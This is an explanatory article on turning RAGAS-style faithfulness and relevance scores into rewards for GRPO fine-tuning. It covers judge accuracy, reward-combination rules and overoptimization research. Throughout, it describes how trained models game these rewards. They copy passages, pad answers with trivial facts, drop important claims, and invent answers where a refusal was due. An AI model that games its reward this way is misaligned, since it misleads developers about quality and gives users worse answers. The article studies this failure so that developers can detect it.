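# Faithfulness and relevance scores as rewards for fine-tuning language models, and how models game them

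## What does it mean to train a model on a judge's score?

Faithfulness and relevance scores are automatic measures of how well a language model answers questions from a set of documents. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the documents support. Answer relevance is how directly an answer, true or false, addresses the question. A second language model usually does the scoring. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known set of such scores, RAGAS, to evaluate question-answering systems without human-written answers. Developers have since begun to use such scores as rewards, adjusting a model until its answers score higher. But a model's score can rise a long way while its answers get no better, or get worse.

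### Answering from retrieved documents

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, pointed out that this knowledge is hard to revise, that it is hard to see where an answer came from, and that the model sometimes produces hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported statements. They proposed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds passages relevant to the question in a collection such as Wikipedia, and a generator writes an answer with those passages as part of its input. The operator can then replace the documents when facts change, and a reader can check the answer against the passages. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and generator together, whereas many later systems paste the passages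 into the prompt of an ordinary language model.

In an example from Es and colleagues, the question asks who directed the film *Oppenheimer* and who plays the title role. The passage, taken from the opening of the film's Wikipedia article, names Christopher Nolan as director and Cillian Murphy as Oppenheimer. The faithful answer names Nolan and Murphy, while the unfaithful one names James Cameron and Tom Cruise. Faithfulness is judged only against the passage, so if the article had wrongly credited Cameron as director, naming him would be faithful.

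A model can give an unfaithful answer even when its prompt contains the right passage. Long answers in particular often contain claims that their sources do not support (Pham, Vu and colleagues, *Copying Is Not Grounding*, 2026), so developers want a way to measure how often this happens.

### Scoring without a reference answer

For the *Oppenheimer* question, a developer could write down the two names and check for them. Few real questions can be checked this way. Many call for several paragraphs, which could be written well in many different ways, and people who build RAG systems usually have no reference answers. Older automatic scores don't help, because they measure how closely an answer resembles a reference. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can check a mathematical solution symbolically or run a program's code, but that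 there is no comparably exact test of whether a long factual answer is right, and human checking is slow and expensive.

A language model acts as a judge when it reads the question, the passages and the answer and assesses the answer without a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the idea credibility by finding that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. In RAGAS's own first test, which used questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, RAGAS scores agreed with human annotators on which of two answers was better in 95% of comparisons for faithfulness and 78% for relevance. The faithfulness comparisons were fairly easy, though, because ChatGPT had written one answer with the page in its prompt and the other without it, and the pages covered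 events more recent than its training data.

Some systems replace the judge with a checker, a smaller model that returns the probability that a text supports a given sentence. Checkers take little compute, which matters when training requires a score for every answer a model produces.

### The fine-tuning loop

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a working language model, called the policy, and makes its high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI describes the process in the guide to its fine-tuning service, which it is winding down and has closed to new users. The developer supplies prompts and a grader that gives each response a numerical score. For each prompt, the service samples several responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this until the prompts run out or the developer stops the run.

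In the guide's example, the model being trained answers questions about a fictional company's security practices. Half of the reward comes from an exact match on a short verdict (yes, no, or needs review). The other half is a judge's score. GPT-4o grades the explanation between 0 and 1, using a prompt that contains the company's policy document and an example answer.

Much recent work runs the loop with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A raw score of 0.8 means little without knowing how hard the question was. Earlier methods handled this by training another model, about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO does without the extra model. It samples a group of *n* answers to the same question, scores them all, and gives answer *i* the advantage

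*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where *r*ᵢ is that answer's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. Pham and colleagues used 8. Suppose four answers to the *Oppenheimer* question have faithfulness scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

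The policy gradient turns these numbers into changes to the weights. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the example, the first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the two middle ones contribute nothing to the gradient. GRPO also caps how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a bad sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the good ones.

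When a group's scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences affect the policy as much as large ones, and some of those small differences will be noise in the judge. For example, scores of 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 produce the same four advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Chen and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics problems, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

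Many training recipes also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model training started from. The multiplier is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and in the main experiments of Pham and colleagues. The rationale is that developers chose and tested the judge on ordinary answers, so its scores are more trustworthy while the policy's answers stay fairly ordinary. The penalty also restrains exploration, so *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out.

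### From yardstick to target

A score can be good enough for comparing finished systems and still contain many mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 45 sets of answers that research groups had submitted to a public evaluation. Both judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. When the humans worked from scratch, the two verdicts matched only 56% of the time. GPT-4o was also more lenient. Of 6,742 cases, it found no support in 1,211, while the humans found none in 2,338. Yet the two ranked the systems in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 means identical order). The human verdicts were also imperfect, since an independent assessor who rechecked a sample of cases agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors.

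Errors like these do little damage to a ranking if they affect all the systems about equally, but they may not stay evenly spread during training. Suppose the judge mostly overrates sentences with a certain confident phrasing. Answers with that phrasing will tend to outscore the rest of their group, so the update will make the phrasing more common in the next batch. Training in effect searches for answers that the judge scores highly, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes good answers from those the judge overrates.

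The two uses also differ in what is being compared. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across the whole collection, its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two thirds of the pairs were tied. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor. GRPO discards that part of the signal because it subtracts the mean score for each prompt's group of answers. Landesberg tested choosing one answer from several and did not train a model, so the result shows how weak the signal can be at the start of training but not what happens later.

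*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general account of what happens later. People choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, because it tracks the real goal across the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as drivers behave roughly like people. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a correlation in each of four realistic settings, including the training of a language model on a learned reward. When they optimized the proxy without restraint, the correlation broke down and the policy ended up worse on the true reward than the one they had started from. A RAG judge that agrees with human readers on today's answers carries the same risk, since that agreement is little evidence that it will score correctly the kinds of answers no present model writes.

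The standard way to see this happening is to train on one scorer and check with a better one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it into a controlled experiment. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer) stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score throughout. It rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

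*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from optimization and the second the loss, which eventually dominates. Training the proxy on more data gave better gold scores and delayed the damage. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues connected the result to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats their experiment as its closest empirical predecessor. The scorers in the Gao experiment were learned models of general preference and had no passages to check responses against, so the shape of the curve carries over to faithfulness judges better than its numbers do.

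### Reward hacking, judge error and metric error

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Formal definitions differ in how much harm they require. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. Their main theorem shows that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. They concede that their definition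 is conservative, since it requires only the possibility of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues require actual harm, meaning that the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Hacking occurs when the bias term grows during training while true quality stalls or falls. This breakdown is useful, but its bias term combines two different faults.

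The *Oppenheimer* question shows the difference between an error by the judge and a fault in the metric. Suppose a policy answers that Nolan directed the film and Tom Cruise stars in it, and the judge accepts the whole sentence because half of it is right. This is a judge error, because the sentence doesn't meet the definition of faithfulness. Now suppose the policy answers that *Oppenheimer* is a 2023 film based on a 2005 biography. The passage supports all of it, so a flawless judge would give it full marks for faithfulness, yet the person asking still doesn't know who directed the film. The fault here is in the metric, which doesn't measure whether the response answers the question. Chen and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and would score very highly for both factuality and detail.

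Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judge error and metric error separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judges check answers against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. To isolate judge error, they compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models from different developers, using the same answers and rubric. To isolate metric error, they asked strong judges to compare answers, first using the rubric and then without it. They found both kinds of error. The stronger panel rejected much of what a weak training judge rewarded. With a stronger training judge that gap shrank, but judges using the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

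Copying is the clearest metric error in RAG. A passage almost always supports a sentence copied from it word for word. Pham and colleagues found that human annotators marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences a model had written itself. Rewarding supported sentences therefore also rewards copying, and would do so even with a more accurate checker.

The distinction matters because it affects whether the usual safeguard, a held-out judge not used in training, works. A stronger judge using the same definition of faithfulness would probably catch the answer that includes Tom Cruise. It would pass the answer about the 2005 biography, which is correct under that definition. Finding the fault in that answer requires a different measurement, such as whether it contains the director's name.

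## How are faithfulness and relevance measured?

Es and colleagues defined three scores in RAGAS, each computed with a few prompts and a simple formula. Faithfulness and answer relevance describe the answer, while context relevance describes the retrieved passages. The prompts run on a language model, so the scores depend on which model is used. Es and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a ChatGPT model from 2023.

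### Faithfulness

In the first step, a model receives the question and the answer and splits the answer into statements. The prompt asks for "one or more statements from each sentence", because a judge can check short claims more easily than long sentences. In the second step, a judge receives the statements and the passages. For each statement it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the passages support the statement. The score is

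*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number that the judge accepted.

RAGAS is also a software library, and its documentation page *Faithfulness* gives an example. The question is where and when Einstein was born. The passage describes him as a German-born physicist and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The passage supports the answer's statement about the place but not its statement about the date, so one of two statements is supported and the score is 0.5.

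The score depends on how the model splits the answer into statements. If it had kept the whole sentence as one statement, the score would have been 0. If it had separated the year from the day, two of three statements would have been right, for a score of 0.67. The scale is also coarse for short answers, since an answer with a single statement can score only 0 or 1.

The verdicts can be looser than the definition suggests. In another example on the same page, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer is 15 January 1967. The passage gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the Super Bowl. The documentation shows a score of 1.0, so the judge must have relied on its training to match the two names to the same game. Most readers would want the answer accepted, but the score then depends on the judge's background knowledge as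 well as the passage, and that knowledge will sometimes be wrong.

### Answer relevance

The relevance score works backwards from the answer. If an answer addresses the question directly, it should be possible to reconstruct the question from the answer alone. A model therefore reads the answer, without the question, and writes *n* questions that the answer would fit. An embedding model then converts each of these, and the real question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The score is the average similarity:

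*AR* = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*)

where *e* is the embedding of the real question and *e*ᵢ is that of the *i*th generated question. The cosine of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can in principle fall to −1, though for this score it usually stays between 0 and 1. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the software generates three questions by default.

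The documentation illustrates the idea with a question about where France is and what its capital is. If an answer says only that France is in western Europe, a model might generate questions about which part of Europe France is in. These questions don't mention a capital, so they match the user's question less closely than questions generated from a full answer would. Even a good answer rarely scores 1, because the generated questions seldom repeat the user's wording. The correct answer to the Super Bowl question, for example, scores 0.917.

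A refusal could score highly under this method. From "I don't know who directed *Oppenheimer*", a model could easily generate "Who directed *Oppenheimer*?", which is almost exactly what the user asked. To prevent this, RAGAS has the model that writes the questions also flag whether the answer is noncommittal. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the RAGAS score, the score is 0 if the model flags the answer every time it generates a question. The instruction in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a log of prompts of this kind, defines noncommittal answers as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" as an example. Neither the original paper nor the metric's current documentation mentions the rule, so a developer could use the score without knowing about it.

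The rule has two side effects. A mostly evasive answer may keep its score, because one unflagged generation out of three is enough to preserve it. And an honest refusal scores 0 even when the passages don't contain the answer. Faithfulness can be undefined for a bare refusal. If the refusal contains no statements to check, the formula divides zero by zero and the developer has to choose a value.

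The *Oppenheimer* question asks who directed the film and who plays the title role. Suppose a policy answers that Christopher Nolan directed it, that it came out in 2023, and that Tom Cruise plays the title role. The passage supports two of the three statements, so faithfulness is 0.67. If the three generated questions have similarities of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.82 to the real one, and the model flags none of them, relevance is 0.88. If the policy replaces Cruise with Cillian Murphy, faithfulness rises to 1, but relevance hardly changes because the corrected answer fits the same questions. If the policy instead says it doesn't know, relevance drops to 0.

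Ragas has kept both formulas through several revisions of its software. *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations* lists version 0.4.3 as the current release. According to Ragas' migration guide, the main change in version 0.4 is to how developers run and record evaluations. Other toolkits, however, use the same names for different quantities. In DeepEval, answer relevancy is the share of an answer's statements that a judge considers relevant to the question, and the standard version uses no embeddings. By that formula, the half-answer about France would get a perfect score, because its only statement is relevant.

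### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues named the dataset behind their 50-page test WikiEval. They chose pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write one question per page that the page's introduction could answer. For each score, they then paired a better answer or context with a worse one. For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered each question once with the introduction and once without it. For answer relevance, they told ChatGPT to answer incompletely and paired the result with its normal answer. For context relevance, they paired the introduction with a version padded with sentences from related pages. Two annotators picked the better item in each pair, agreeing about 95% of the time on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance. They discussed the cases where they disagreed.

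The table gives the share of pairs in which each method agreed with the annotators. The two alternatives to RAGAS used ChatGPT with a definition of the quality being measured. In one, ChatGPT rated each item from 0 to 10, and in the other, it chose between the two items in each pair.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
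| ChatGPT rating, 0–10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Breaking the task into steps clearly helped a model of that generation, which did little better than chance when it chose the more faithful answer without them. Es and colleagues attributed the lower figure for answer relevance to subtle differences between the answers. They found context relevance hardest to evaluate, because ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences in a longer text.

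The faithfulness pairs were easy enough that a judge could often pick the better answer without finding a specific error in the other. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older and much cruder methods on the same pairs. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share, picked the more faithful answer 86% and 90% of the time. RAGAS with GPT-4o as the judge scored 94%, counting ties as half, which is only 8 points higher than BLEU and 4 points higher than ROUGE-L.

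Fifty pairs is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 0.78 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.87. WikiEval is enough to show that RAGAS beat the two simpler ways of prompting ChatGPT, but not to estimate how often RAGAS's verdicts on individual statements are wrong.

### Harder tests of the judges

A more realistic test uses answers from models that had the documents but still made unsupported claims. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) contains about 100,000 examples from 12 datasets covering medicine, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote most of the answers. Depending on the dataset, between 1% and 20% of the answers contained at least one sentence that the documents didn't support.

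Friel and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen faithful answer above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. RAGAS, using a judge from 2023 (GPT-3.5), scored between 0.52 and 0.70 depending on the dataset, and was close to guessing on several of them. A much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, that Friel and colleagues trained on their own data scored between 0.64 and 0.87. Part of that lead may come from the small model learning GPT-4's labeling habits, because GPT-4 labeled both the training and test data. However, GPT-4's labels agreed with human ones 93% of the time on a set of questions about a Jeep manual, the one dataset where Friel and colleagues compared them.

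*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate small judge for each score, using questions and answers that a language model had generated from the developer's own documents. Its bad examples were answers taken from other passages and answers written to contradict the right passage. On answer relevance, these judges classified 79% to 97% of cases correctly across six datasets, compared with 69% to 78% for RAGAS. The irrelevant answers in that test came from other questions, so they should have been fairly easy to spot.

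ARES also uses at least 150 human-labelled examples to estimate how far the judge's average is off, then adjusts the average accordingly. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the faithfulness judge on two sets of real answers that people had marked as supported or unsupported by the source. The first set contained dialogue replies. People had marked 45.8% of them as faithful, and ARES estimated 47.8%. For the second set, based on news articles, the figures were 85.9% and 83.5%.

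Those estimates are good, but they rest on inaccurate individual verdicts. The judge was right about only 62.5% of the dialogue replies. On the news set it was right 84.0% of the time, slightly less often than if it had accepted every answer. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average, which is enough for comparing systems, but it doesn't correct the individual verdicts that would serve as rewards in training.

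A harder test from 2025, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each pair differing in one quality such as faithfulness or conciseness. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues used it to compare existing judges with reward models they had trained for retrieval settings. A judge that compares two answers is counted as correct only if it picks the better one whichever order they appear in, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows selected results, in percent.

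| Quality that differs | OpenAI o1 (guessing: 25) | Skywork 27B, general reward model (guessing: 50) | RAGferee 24B (guessing: 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, question answering | 48.4 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3 | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Refusing when the passages lack the answer | 48.4 | 23.2 | 81.6 |

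o1 did well on faithfulness in question answering, which was among the easier tasks, but was much less reliable on summaries. Its conciseness score was below chance, which could mean that it preferred longer answers or that its choice depended on which answer came first. InternLM-2 7B, a general reward model, preferred the concise answer only 16% of the time, and order can't explain that result because the model scores each answer separately. The conciseness pairs are meant to catch answers that copy material from the passages without digesting it, so a judge that prefers the less concise answer would tend to favor copying.

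The existing judges in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The differences between tasks will probably remain even as the percentages change. In 2025, a judge that was good at spotting unsupported claims could still be poor at deciding whether a model should have refused or had written too much.

### Checkers and trained evaluators

The computation needed for scoring matters more in training than in evaluation. The original RAGAS procedure calls a language model at least twice per answer to score faithfulness, once to split the answer into statements and once to judge them. A training run that samples 8 answers to each of 10,000 questions would need at least 160,000 calls for faithfulness alone. Many developers therefore use a smaller model for some or all of the scoring.

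The simplest replacement is a checker such as MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024. It reads the document and the sentence once and writes no explanation. A developer can count the sentences that score above a threshold, or average the probabilities to get a smoother reward. Ragas offers a similar option for the verdict step, Vectara's small open model HHEM-2.1-Open, but a language model still has to split the answer into statements. Skipping the split saves another call but makes the score cruder, because a sentence that names Nolan as director and Cruise as star then passes or fails as a whole.

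In a single pass, the small model in *RAGBench* produces a probability for every token of the answer and estimates which parts of the documents are relevant and which parts the answer used.

Li and colleagues kept the full RAGAS procedure but trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do all of it in one go. Their evaluator, RAG-Zeval, lists the claims in an answer, quotes evidence for each from the passages, and gives its verdicts. They trained it with GRPO, so in this case the judge is the model that reinforcement learning changes. The obstacle was a lack of labels, since nobody had marked the right claims and verdicts for thousands of answers. Li and colleagues got around this by generating answers whose order of faithfulness they could assume. For each question they had a language model write several answers, choosing each token from

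softmax[(1 + α) *P*(token with passages) − α *P*(token without passages)]

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With α = 0 the model answers normally. With α = −1 the passages drop out of the expression, and the model answers from memory. At −1.4 it actively avoids what the passages would suggest. The lower the α, the less faithful the answer should be.

The evaluator then scored each answer by the share of its claims that were supported. It earned a reward of 1 if the scores ranked all the answers correctly, plus up to 0.5 for quoting its evidence word for word, and lost 0.5 if its output was in the wrong format. Early in training, the evaluator began to split answers into many more claims, because finer splits made it easier to tell the answers apart. Training can therefore change the denominator of the faithfulness score, even when the model being trained is the evaluator.

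RAG-Zeval reached 99% on WikiEval, but its training examples differed in much the same way as WikiEval's pairs, by how much the writer relied on the passage. A second, more informative test measured how well scores matched human preferences on 280 pairs of answers when the evaluator checked the claims against a reference answer. Training raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.50, the same as GPT-4o reached with a similar claim-by-claim procedure called RAG-Checker. So a much smaller model can match a large judge here, although neither model's scores follow human preferences very closely.

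Coman and colleagues gave up the separate steps altogether. RAGferee is a family of reward models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, that read the question, passages and answer and return a single number. They learned from about 4,000 pairs of answers to web search questions, which DeepSeek-V3 had labelled. In most pairs the preferred answer addresses the question and agrees with the passages, while the rejected one fails on one of those counts. In a tenth of the pairs the passages don't contain the answer, and the preferred response is a refusal. Training adjusts the model so that

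*P*(preferred answer wins) = σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

is as high as possible, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

When Coman and colleagues trained the models without the passages, the 24-billion-parameter version's overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from about 75% to 57%, not far above guessing. RAGferee treats refusals more sensibly than RAGAS does, because it learned to prefer a refusal when the passages are insufficient. However, you can't tell from its single score whether an answer lost points for inventing a fact or for failing to address the question.

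### What the formulas leave out

Even if every verdict were correct, both scores would leave out some information. The faithfulness verdicts don't use the question, the relevance score doesn't use the passages, and neither formula includes a correct answer or any other independent source of facts.

Neither score therefore measures whether the retrieved passages are true. If a retrieved manual is out of date, a policy that corrects it from its own knowledge loses faithfulness points, and the relevance score can't offset the loss.

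Completeness is missing too. Faithfulness measures what share of an answer the passages support, but not what share of the useful material in the passages the answer includes. Friel and colleagues define a separate score for this:

completeness = length of relevant text that the answer uses / length of all relevant text

Suppose the passages list six side effects of a drug, at about equal length, and the answer mentions one of them. Its faithfulness is 1 and its completeness is 1/6. Es and colleagues intended the relevance score to penalize incomplete answers, and it can when an answer ignores part of the question, as in the example about France. It is much less sensitive to an incomplete list, because a model given only the one side effect may well generate a question about the drug's side effects, which is what the user asked.

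Neither formula has a term for wording, so a copied sentence counts as much as an accurate explanation in the policy's own words. Faithfulness also doesn't measure how specific a statement is. A passage that supports a specific claim also supports the vaguer claims that follow from it, so stating that *Oppenheimer* had a director gets the same credit as stating that the director was Christopher Nolan. The rule for evasive answers may catch some vague responses, but it affects only the relevance score.

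Every statement also has equal weight, however trivial. An answer with three supported statements out of four scores 0.75. Adding four obvious facts from the passage raises the score to 0.88 (7/8), although the unsupported statement is still there. Deleting that statement from the original answer raises the score to 1, even if it was true and the one thing the user wanted to know.

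## How do the scores become a reward?

GRPO uses a single number as the reward for each answer, so a developer who measures both faithfulness and relevance has to combine the two scores. The rule for combining them determines how much a policy can offset a loss in one score with a gain in the other.

### Sum, product and gate

A common rule is a weighted sum:

*R* = *wF* + (1 − *w*)*AR*

where *F* is faithfulness, *AR* is answer relevance and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) gives a weighted sum, in that case of a citation score and a correctness score, as the general form of the reward for models that answer from retrieved passages. A sum sets a fixed exchange rate. With equal weights, a policy loses nothing by giving up 0.2 of relevance for 0.2 of faithfulness, whatever the two scores were to begin with. It can even give up one score completely, since a perfectly faithful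 but irrelevant answer still earns half the maximum.

If the reward is the product of faithfulness and relevance, *R* = *F* × *AR*, a zero in either score makes the reward zero. Proportional changes matter, so doubling faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.4 makes up for halving relevance, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes up for only an 11% drop in relevance. A policy therefore gains most by improving whichever score is lower. When both scores are high, the product behaves much like an equal-weight sum.

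A gate sets the reward to 0 unless one score reaches a threshold. For example, the reward could equal relevance if faithfulness is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. High relevance then can't make up for faithfulness below 0.75, but raising faithfulness above 0.75 doesn't increase the reward. An answer with four statements could include an invented one without lowering its reward, as long as the judge accepts the other three. If the policy can't yet reach the threshold, every answer in a group may get a reward of 0, and the group then contributes nothing to training.

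Some developers require the correct format and add up the other scores. In *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), an answer without the required tags earns 0, while a well-formed one earns rewards for accuracy and for citing about the right number of passages. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also treats the format as a hard constraint. It uses GRPO to train a model on the sum of three judged scores: relevance, the share of claims that are verifiable, and the share that are faithful, which here means consistent with the model's own reasoning rather than with retrieved passages. Chen and colleagues' factuality reward also has terms for detail and relevance.

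### Four answers to one question

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same question:

- The full answer makes five statements, and the passages support four of them. It addresses the question well.
- The copied sentence comes word for word from a passage and covers most of the question.
- The refusal says only that the model doesn't know.
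- The unsupported answer is fluent and addresses the question, but the passages support only one of its five statements.

The refusal makes no claims, so its faithfulness is undefined, and implementations differ in what they return. The example uses a score of 1.0. The table shows the advantage GRPO would give each answer under four rules. The gate described above has a threshold of 0.75 here.

| Answer | (*F*, *AR*) | Faithfulness alone | Equal-weight mean | Product | Gate |
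|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | (0.8, 0.9) | +0.15 | +0.99 | +1.01 | +1.23 |
| Copied sentence | (1.0, 0.7) | +0.76 | +0.99 | +0.94 | +0.74 |
| Refusal | (1.0, 0) | +0.76 | −1.22 | −1.28 | −0.98 |
| Unsupported answer | (0.2, 0.95) | −1.68 | −0.75 | −0.67 | −0.98 |

With faithfulness alone, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Copying and refusing both score higher than the full answer, which loses points for its one unsupported statement. The refusal scores well only because we stipulated a score of 1.0 for it. If the software's default, which a developer could easily overlook, were 0 instead, the refusal's advantage would fall from +0.76 to −1.21, and the policy would learn never to refuse.

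The equal-weight mean gives the full answer and the copied sentence 0.85 each, so training reinforces them equally. The full answer scores highest when the weight on faithfulness is between about 0.08 and 0.5, and the copied sentence scores highest above that. This range depends on these particular scores, and a developer can't know in advance what it would be for real answers.

Under the product, the full answer scores slightly higher than the copied sentence, at 0.72 against 0.70, but one more judging error would reverse that lead. If the judge wrongly rejected another of the full answer's five statements, its faithfulness would fall to 0.6 and its reward to 0.54. The lead also depends on the copied sentence not answering part of the question. If a passage contained a sentence that addressed the question as well as the full answer does, copying that sentence would score higher under both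 the mean and the product, and would tie under the gate.

The gate favors the full answer most clearly, but only because its threshold happens to suit this example. At a threshold of 0.9, the full answer would receive no reward, and only the copied sentence would have a positive advantage.

The unsupported answer gets a higher reward than the refusal under both the mean and the product. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should refuse, but the reward favors making something up.

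*GDPO* (2026) proposes computing the advantages for each score separately and then adding them, because adding the scores first can hide differences between groups. For instance, two answers with total rewards of 0 and 2 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1. In the four-answer example, the separate calculation breaks the tie between the full answer and the copied sentence, but it favors the copied sentence, by 0.93 to 0.84. Faithfulness varies slightly less than relevance in this group, so dividing each score by its own standard deviation makes a point of faithfulness count for more. The effective weights therefore change from one group to the next.

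### The commercial services

OpenAI's fine-tuning service let developers write the rule as a formula. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a combined grader that runs several graders on the same response and calculates one reward from their results. The documentation's example checks a name and an email address and averages the two scores, so a response with the wrong email can score at most 0.5. Formulas can use ordinary arithmetic and functions such as the minimum, so a developer could use the mean or product of faithfulness and relevance as the reward. The documentation lists no comparison operator, but rounding down can act as a gate. For example, floor(*F* + 0.25) × *AR* is zero unless faithfulness is at least 0.75.

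Two restrictions made it hard to reproduce the RAGAS scores exactly. RAGAS computes relevance from cosine similarities between embeddings, which the service offered for evaluation but not for training. Developers could write a grader in Python, but the code ran without network access, so it couldn't call a language model as a judge. The practical alternative was to prompt a judge model for each score. The judge's response format had room for reasoning steps, so a single prompt could tell it to list an answer's statements and check each one.

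OpenAI is closing the service in stages. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it also shut out organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already. In *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and in *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026.

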